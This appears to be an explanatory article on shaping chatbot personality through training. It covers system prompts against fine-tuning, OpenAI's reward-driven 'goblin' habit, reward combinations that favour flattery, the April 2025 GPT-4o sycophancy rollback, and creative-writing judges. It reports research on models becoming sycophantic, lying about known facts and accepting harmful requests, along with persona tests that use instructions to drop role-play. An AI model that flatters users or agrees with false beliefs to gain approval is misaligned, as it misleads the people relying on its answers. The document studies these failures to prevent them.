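The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. But on a test of whether models lie about facts they know, lying fell after the two fine-tuning stages, then rose back close to its original rate after the reinforcement learning, even though honesty was one of the rules the judge enforced. The rewarded questions came from the constitution, and doing well on them evidently didn't guarantee honesty on a different kind of question.

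### System prompts compared with training

Setting a tone with a system prompt, an instruction the developer places before the conversation, is easier than training it into the model. The developer can change the prompt in minutes, give different users different versions, and remove it if it goes wrong. But a prompted tone is also easier to override than a trained one. OpenAI notes that a saved memory or an instruction given during the chat can reduce or hide a chosen personality. This is useful for a user who wants a serious answer, but less convenient for a company that wants its chatbot to keep one character.

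Maiya and colleagues tested how well models keep a persona by adding instructions such as a request to ignore role-play and answer naturally. They trained a classifier to predict the intended persona from each reply. Models that had only a system prompt often fell back into a generic assistant's voice, while the trained models kept their character best on average. In another test, the original model answered first, and the trained model then continued after the prompt "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 means the classifier always identified the persona, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 after the DPO stage and 0.95 after the full recipe.

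GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, also found the trained models' replies more coherent than the prompted models' in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the chosen answers, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability except with the harmful persona. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona whose description includes telling hard truths.

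Developers can combine the two methods. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a model with a default style trained for business customers, who can also add their own instructions. But *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models less sensitive to persona prompts. A badly chosen persona then does less harm in mathematics, but the model is also worse at staying in character when a user wants it to. Mixing different personas into the training prompts raised a measure of persona fidelity by 11.4% compared with the standard method.

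A prompt may also fail to override a trained behavior. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to accept every harmful request in their test, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of the requests, while the original model accepted none.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for one of ChatGPT's personalities unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures, so ChatGPT got into the habit of using them. The personality, Nerdy, was one that users could select, and its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded replies that suited this personality, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

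The first sign came in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases caused little alarm at the time. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

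The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in one personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy.

The system prompt's instruction to be playful could explain some of that. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. The audit compared how each reward signal scored outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because the words could otherwise seem to raise scores merely by appearing more often in easy tasks. The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets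 audited.

That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the reply, because a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring both versions would isolate the word's effect, but OpenAI does not report doing this. The distinction may not have mattered much for the policy, because a method such as GRPO reinforces every token in a high-scoring reply. It would make "goblin" more likely even if the high score came from the jokes around it.

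OpenAI also tracked the two words during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The absolute changes could still be very different. For example, if goblins went from 1 in 100 replies to 3 in 100 under Nerdy, they might go from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 elsewhere. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Goblins* reports a rise of 3,881% under Nerdy from one model version to the next and a fall of 7% under the Professional personality, though these figures do not appear in the text of OpenAI's account. If they are right, the habit did not spread to every setting.

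OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a feedback loop through reused training data. The reward made goblins more common in rollouts, and some rollouts then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. These examples made the model more likely to write about goblins, which gave later reinforcement learning more of them to reward. For example, if 1 reply in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a group of 16 replies has about a 1.6% chance of containing one. At 1 reply in 20, the chance is 56%. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

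OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a quick fix, because removing the habit itself would have required more training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. It tells the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or several other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

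### How far a trained style spreads

The GPT-5.5 result is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward had caused the spread. Another reward might have favoured the same metaphors everywhere, or the reused examples might have taught the habit without any direct transfer from one prompt to another. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train copies of one model with and without the Nerdy reward, and with and without the reused goblin examples. It published no such experiment, and says that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

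Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that doesn't show whether the habit had spread beyond Nerdy either. Nerdy produced two-thirds of the mentions, so removing it would have lowered the total in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues ran a controlled test on small models, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained the models on replies that all mentioned a goblin and varied the system prompt. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. The habit spread much more to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". After that training, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts.

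Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's replies under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default changes this shared persona, so the habit spreads. They measured closeness from the model's internal activations before training. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits learned under prompts further from the default tended to spread less, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

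That evidence suggests a reward applied only to Nerdy should have had little effect elsewhere. But the result changed when the model had already learned about goblins without a system prompt. The table averages results over three persona prompts.

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
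| Without a system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model to mention goblins under a persona prompt left them almost absent from its responses without that prompt. In a model that already had the habit, the same training raised the rate without the prompt from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop well, since further rewards under Nerdy could have increased goblins everywhere once reused examples had made them part of ChatGPT's default manner. It doesn't explain how the habit first spread beyond Nerdy. Also, a reward that favours some goblins teaches the habit much more weakly than thousands of examples that all contain one.

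Behaviour rewarded in one context can spread to others during reinforcement learning, and sometimes developers want it to. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares two models that received identical data for 95% of the training compute. For the remaining 5%, one received ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other received health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The second model's improvements extended to evaluations outside its training data. The goblin case lacks this kind of controlled comparison, but the study concerns broad traits, which may spread more readily than a favourite word.

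A judge's preferences can also reach a policy without appearing in any reply. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small models to write lists of invented words or numbers, scored by a judge that preferred one animal. They penalised any list that broke the format, so the animals' names could not earn a reward. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the policy's preference moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred another. The effects were tiny. Kim and Choi's illustration is a shift that changes the relative likelihood of the two names by about 7%, and in several experiments the policy's sampled answers did not change at all. Still, an audit that searches rollouts for a word, as OpenAI's did, could not find a preference transmitted this way.

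Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. They added a KL penalty for changing the model's replies when there is no system prompt, but not under the training prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and its rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing the original model's replies into the training data worked about as well.

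They have not tried the penalty on a tone learned through reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement learning test on programming tasks, the penalty almost eliminated an unwanted shortcut, even under the prompt used for training. That is ideal for a shortcut, but the same effect on a tone could stop the chatbot from learning the personality at all.

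## Keeping user approval from rewarding flattery

A developer who rewards a chatbot for tone, correctness, safety and user approval has to combine these scores into one. The method matters most when the scores conflict, which often happens when the most useful answer is one the user doesn't want to hear.

### Combining several rewards

Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a cat café and asks what the chatbot thinks. The chatbot could answer candidly that the rent is higher than the income the user expects, or it could flatter the user by praising their courage and suggesting a name for the café. In this invented example, a judge scores the candid answer 0.8 for quality and the flattering answer 0.5. A model fitted to users' ratings scores the candid answer 0.4 for approval and the flattering answer 0.9.

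The simplest combination is a weighted sum. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, the rewards are:

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two answers score the same when w, the weight on approval, is 0.375. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher. Because GRPO magnifies small gaps in score, in a group containing only these two answers, raising the weight from 37% to 38% would make training reinforce the flattering answer as strongly as it had reinforced the candid one.

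The break-even weight is the gap in quality divided by the sum of the gaps in quality and approval, which here is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. It therefore depends on how widely each scorer spreads its scores. A judge with a narrower spread might give the candid answer 0.7 for quality and the flattering one 0.6. The flattering answer would then win once approval had more than 16.7% of the weight. A developer who changes the judge can therefore give approval more influence without changing its weight.

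Other rules treat the same four scores differently. Where a rule in the table uses weights, quality and approval each get half.

| Rule | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Weighted sum, but zero if quality is below 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, counting approval only up to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, minus 0.2 for flattery | 0.60 | 0.50 |

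The harmonic mean of two scores is twice their product divided by their sum, and a low score on either one pulls it down sharply. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) uses it to combine several measures of empathy, so that a policy has to do well on all of them, and adds a penalty for poor or padded answers. The harmonic mean works well when the developer wants every score to be high, but it works badly for the café because it penalizes the candid answer for its low user approval.

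A quality threshold works like the gate in a rubric and fails in the same way if the judge overrates a flattering answer and lets it through. A cap on approval still rewards the policy for not annoying people, but gives it nothing extra for pleasing them beyond the cap. A penalty for flattery requires a judge that can recognise it.

### Why approval favours agreement

A developer could avoid the problem by ignoring approval, but would lose useful information. Users know whether a recipe worked or an answer missed their question, but a judge reading the conversation may not. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the user with the café plan can give one months before finding out whether the café can pay its rent.

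*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher preference ratings. It also describes research in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average than people did in comparable responses. Based on three experiments in that research, with 2,405 participants, the review concludes that short-term satisfaction and later social judgments can move in opposite directions.

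In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a preference like this changes a policy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. If training changes the policy only slightly, agreement increases when the agreeing replies have the higher average score.

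The size of the effect can be estimated from the formula for the best policy, in which each reply's probability grows with exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.1 higher than every correction. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise 2.7 times and the rate reaches 40%. With β at 0.02, it reaches 97%. If the reference model is accurate on the subject and agrees only 1% of the time, the rate rises to about 3% with β at 0.1 and 60% with β at 0.02.

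Average scores can be misleading when training is more intensive. If most replies that agree with the user score badly but a few score extremely well, a little training makes agreement rarer, but a lot of training can make it more common. A developer who checks for sycophancy early in a run could therefore wrongly conclude that training is reducing it. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tested.

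### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI typically tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. This update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight any signal had.

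Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, and the candid answer leads 0.68 to 0.62. The developer then tries two new signals, each with a weight of 0.1 on top of the existing reward. Both signals score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The candid answer still leads 0.72 to 0.71 with either signal alone, but it loses 0.80 to 0.76 when both are added.

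Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. However, OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if it hasn't become more useful, so the A/B results were weak evidence that the new reward was safe.

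OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the good test results. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described this as the wrong decision.

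The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

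In an "early assessment" published a week after the release, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. The thumbs signal is the most plausible cause, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. As with the goblins, OpenAI published no training runs that left out one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

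### Whether warmth itself causes errors

A model might learn flattery from imitating kind writing as well as from user approval, because people often soften or avoid the truth to seem kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, appeared in July 2025.

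The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained each model on the rewritten responses with supervised fine-tuning. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the effects of a warm style but not the effects of rewarding it.

The study compared each warm model with its original on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, medical exam questions and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

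The difference grew when the user seemed vulnerable. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.24 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

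Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls:

- On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained more errors. Allowing for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
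- The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
- A system prompt asking for warmth produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

The cold models are the best evidence that warmth was to blame, because they had the same kind of training on the same conversations. But a cold rewrite is also more concise and direct, which may help accuracy. A better comparison would use responses with no deliberate change of tone.

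Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on either the original responses or warm rewrites. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across the three models.

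| Test | Trained on original responses | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On average, the models lost about as much accuracy when trained on the original responses as when trained on warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. The results varied by model, though. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more with warm rewrites than with the original responses, while the DeepSeek model lost 9 points less.

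The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their three larger models, and the only model that lost general knowledge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning may damage small models whatever the tone, but make larger ones less accurate only when the tone is warm. Shi and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about flattery, because Llama sided with the user 96% of the time on their sycophancy test even before fine-tuning, so warmth could hardly increase it.

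### Rewards from users who want reassurance

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested approval as a reward more directly in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a model with 7 billion parameters in conversations with simulated users. Another language model played each user and reported how the user felt, and the user's final emotional state was the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model being trained couldn't see which ones. These users make up 24.6% of all users in RLVER, the original version of the training environment. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50%.

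They tested the trained policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the writer they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers whom readers had blamed. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of training users who wanted reassurance raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. With no such users, it stayed between 34% and 36%.

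The policy could still distinguish blameless writers from blamed ones and endorsed the blameless at a higher rate, but it now endorsed both more often than before. In effect, the users who wanted reassurance had changed the answers that everyone received. Writers who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong got almost no protection. Averaged over the runs with 24.6% and 50% reassurance-seekers, endorsement of blamed writers rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 points when they made no particular request.

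Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reward with a seemingly neutral judge that rated the whole conversation from 1 to 10, but this didn't solve the problem. The judge wasn't told what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. When the share of reassurance-seekers rose from zero to 50%, endorsement of blamed writers who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 points under the emotional reward. The conversations included users' reactions, so the judge probably gave higher scores to those with happier users. A developer who removes thumbs ratings from the reward may therefore still reward approval if the judge can see how users respond.

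Telling the policy during training what each user wanted made it treat users differently, but not more fairly. It endorsed at least 96% of writers who wanted reassurance, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others.

These results come from small models and simulated users, and the effect depends on how the simulator represents people who want reassurance. Still, the cause is clearer than in the GPT-4o case because the researchers changed only the mix of users.

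### Penalising flattery

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a countermeasure that works on the reward directly. During training, a language model judges how severe any undesirable behaviour in a rollout is, and xAI lowers the rollout's reward accordingly. The card names deception, sycophancy and overconfidence among the tendencies that concern the company. In simplified form:

reward = r_task − λ · severity

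λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the café example, with quality and approval weighted equally, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher than the candid one before the penalty. If the judge rates flattery at 0.5 in the flattering answer and 0 in the candid one, λ has to be above 0.2 for the candid answer to score higher.

xAI applies the penalty in two ways. It can build training situations that tend to bring out the behaviour, or add the penalty across several kinds of training task. For sycophancy, the first approach might use prompts in which users state mistaken beliefs. Such prompts matter because flattery may be rare on ordinary ones, and the penalty has nothing to act on in a group without any. A penalty across many tasks can still catch flattery in situations that the developer didn't think to build.

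The card doesn't give the judge's instructions, the value of λ or a comparison with a model trained without the penalty. Grok 4.20 changed its answers less often than Grok 4 when users suggested wrong ones, but the two models scored about the same on xAI's own test of sycophancy. Neither result isolates the effect of the penalty.

Deciding what to penalise is also difficult. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's:

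penalty = 0.1 · max(0, similarity − 0.3)

The threshold lets the policy show some sympathy without penalty. But the largest possible penalty is 0.07, too small to overcome the flattering answer's lead of 0.1 in the café example. The penalty also doesn't measure flattery itself, so it could lower the score of a sad reply to a grieving user that flatters no one and miss a calm reply that endorses an angry user's bad plan. The proposal is untested.

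Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original rate, rather than penalising all agreement, which would punish the policy for agreeing with users who are right. In the earlier example with a constant gap, the penalty would be 0.1 points for each agreeing reply. The policy would still agree with 20% of false beliefs, so the method stops training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there.

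Zhang and colleagues tested several of their own penalties on endorsement, with inconsistent results. One penalty took account of who was at fault. Across three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, it removed all of the extra endorsement in one, part of it in another and none in the third. It protected blameless writers from unfair criticism better than a penalty on all endorsement did. The researchers suggest checking the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged, but they don't offer a tested fix.

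*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) rewards honesty without using a judge to detect flattery. It adapts Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for scoring survey answers when there is no answer key. Each rollout in a group gives an answer and predicts what the other rollouts will answer. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than the rollouts predicted. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and in large enough groups, a rollout that reports its own view gets a higher reward on average than one that repeats the user's. The proof covers only the rewards and doesn't guarantee that training will produce an honest policy.

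### Training warmth and candour together

A chatbot can still be both kind and honest. It can sympathise with the café owner's hopes and also say that the rent is too high. In a sample of 150 replies from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a human annotator found 52 that were warm and also named the writer's fault. The automatic judges classified only 7 of those 52 as endorsements.

Their training without reassurance-seekers is also encouraging, because the policy learned from users' emotions for 100 steps without becoming more likely to endorse people at fault. However, the researchers don't show that it became noticeably warmer, so it isn't clear that the training achieved both aims.

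Shi and colleagues tried to teach models when to be warm. They built 4,803 training examples whose tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on warm answers to every prompt. Both versions mostly avoided the large losses from the earlier conversations. TruthfulQA scores, for example, fell by no more than 4 points.

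Matching the tone to the situation worked better than uniform warmth on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The three models trained on uniformly warm answers each lost between 9 and 23 points for honesty. With matched tones, Qwen gained 20 points, while Llama lost 8 and DeepSeek lost 6. The models also resisted users' opinions slightly more often than before, but still gave in more than 90% of the time. Their counselling scores changed little or fell. None of them became clearly both warmer and more candid.

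These experiments again used supervised fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also tried GRPO once, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A small judge model scored each rollout on three aspects of empathy, and the reward combined the scores with a harmonic mean. It also added a term for general quality, including accuracy, at half weight, and subtracted points for answers over 768 tokens. In principle, this rewarded both warmth and accuracy.

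| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling quality, out of 5 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| Medical exam questions | 61% | 63% |

The model became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and contradicted its own beliefs more often. The judge had no reference answers, so it could reward an answer that sounded accurate but wasn't. This was a single run, and Shi and colleagues didn't repeat it with the quality term alone, the equivalent of their control without added warmth. The declines could therefore come from rewarding empathy or from GRPO training on this narrow set of emotional conversations.

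## Rewarding creative writing without losing variety

Rewards for warmth and candour apply to one reply at a time, and so do most rewards for good writing. In fiction, this misses repetition across replies. If a thousand people ask a chatbot for a story, each may receive a good one even if most of the stories are about a lighthouse keeper.

### What "creative" can mean

Researchers use the word "creativity" for quality, novelty and variety, but they have to measure each one differently. Quality is a property of a single piece. Novelty is the distance between a piece and earlier ones, so it depends on which earlier ones the comparison includes. Variety is how much pieces by the same model differ from each other, so only a set of pieces can have it.

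*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines a creative response as one that is good and departs from a reference set of responses, and a creative system as one that reliably writes such responses and makes them different from one another. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Because nobody can check a story against all of history, the paper uses the first, weaker standard and compares a model's responses with the ones it usually gives.

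Diversity collapse, which many researchers call mode collapse, is a narrowing of the range of answers a model gives to the same or similar prompts. Variety is not always desirable. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that users want one consistent answer about the capital of France but a range of answers when they brainstorm. Dhingra also distinguishes a model that repeats itself from different models that converge on the same ideas, and notes that stories with different wording can still share a plot.

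A judge that reads one story at a time can assess its quality, and its novelty if the judge has earlier stories to compare or knows which ideas are common, but it cannot assess variety. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to each of ten different stories. A policy that writes all ten equally often earns an average reward of 0.9, and so does one that always writes the same story. GRPO compares only the scores within a group, so it treats ten copies of one story the same as ten different stories with equal scores. For the same reason, a better score on a writing benchmark, such as the one xAI reports for Grok 4.1 on Creative Writing v3, does not necessarily mean more variety.

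### How a small preference narrows the range

A reward that ignores variety can still reduce it. If the judge scores one kind of story even slightly higher, training with the standard objective favours that kind much more strongly than the difference in scores suggests.

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026), training is a competition between possible answers, in which an answer's share grows while its fitness is above average. With only a reward and a KL penalty, the fitness of an answer y is:

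fitness(y) = r(y) − β · (1 + ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)))

A high reward raises an answer's fitness, but the fitness falls as the answer becomes more common than it was in the reference model. The shares stop changing when every answer has the same fitness, C. Setting the right-hand side equal to C and solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z collects the terms that are the same for every answer, and its value makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula given earlier for the best policy.

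Suppose half of the reference model's stories for a prompt are about a lighthouse, 30% are about a lost dog and 20% are about a bank robbery. Readers like them equally, but the judge scores the lighthouse stories 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, this difference multiplies the weight of the lighthouse stories by e, or 2.72. Their weight becomes 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36, while the other stories' weights still add up to 0.5, so the lighthouse stories' share rises to 1.36/1.86, or 73%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is e², or 7.39, and the share rises to 88%.

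| Kind of story (invented for illustration) | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Lost dog | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| Bank robbery | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| Chance that two stories are of the same kind | 38% | 57% | 78% |

The average reward rises by only 0.02 points in one case and 0.04 in the other. A developer watching the reward would see a slight improvement, even though the policy now writes almost exclusively about lighthouses. A small preference in the judge can dominate because the formula divides it by β and uses the result as an exponent.

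If the judge scored all three kinds equally, the formula would leave their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%. Real training is less stable because each update uses only a small sample of answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar studied GRPO on reasoning problems with several correct solutions that earn the same reward. They found that when chance variation in sampling reduces a solution's share, nothing restores it without a term that protects diversity. A kind of story could therefore become rarer by chance, even if it is as good as the others.

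### A reward model for stories

The preference for lighthouses was arbitrary. A judge that scored stories as good readers do would at least narrow the policy towards better ones, but literary taste is hard to teach to a model.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tried to teach creative writing. Their judge model receives character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next part and two possible continuations. It writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then picks the better continuation.

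According to the paper's main text, professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then made a choice in each pair and wrote its reasons. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first. They fine-tuned the judge on these, then used GRPO to train it on the remaining pairs and on new pairs on which several language models agreed. However, according to an appendix, the preference data came from models such as Gemini and Claude, so it is unclear how much the screenwriters' preferences shaped the judge.

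The test is clearer. It used 500 pairs that professional screenwriters had labelled, and random guessing would agree with them half the time.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 62.0% |
| Trained judge, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% |
| Trained judge, 14 billion parameters | 66.7% |
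| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 68.3% |

With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The largest judge's lead over Claude is probably real, but the differences between the three sizes could be due to chance. The largest judge still disagreed with the screenwriters on almost a third of the pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable, because screenwriters also disagree with one another. But if the judge consistently favors qualities that the screenwriters don't, a story model trained on its choices will learn to favor them too.

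Li and colleagues then used the judge to train a story model with 72 billion parameters. Because the judge only compares stories, they picked one story at random from each GRPO group and had the judge compare the others with it. A story earned 1 point if it was judged better and lost 1 point if it was judged worse.

Human annotators compared stories written for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model's story to one from the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of cases, preferred the earlier model's story in 17.5%, and judged the rest ties. The trained model won 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4%. When only the reward model differed, stories from the model trained with the new judge won 62.7% of the time against stories from the model trained with the conventional reward model. This is good evidence that training with a more accurate judge produces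 stories people prefer. However, the annotators compared individual stories, and the researchers did not measure whether the model's stories became more alike.

### A rubric for each request

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, replace the general judge of stories with a rubric for each writing request. Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 criteria for the request, merges them into five to eight, and describes what a reply must do to earn each range of marks. It then scores the rollouts against the rubric. Unusually, the policy also reads the rubric before it writes. When a user makes a new request, a small model supplies the rubric.

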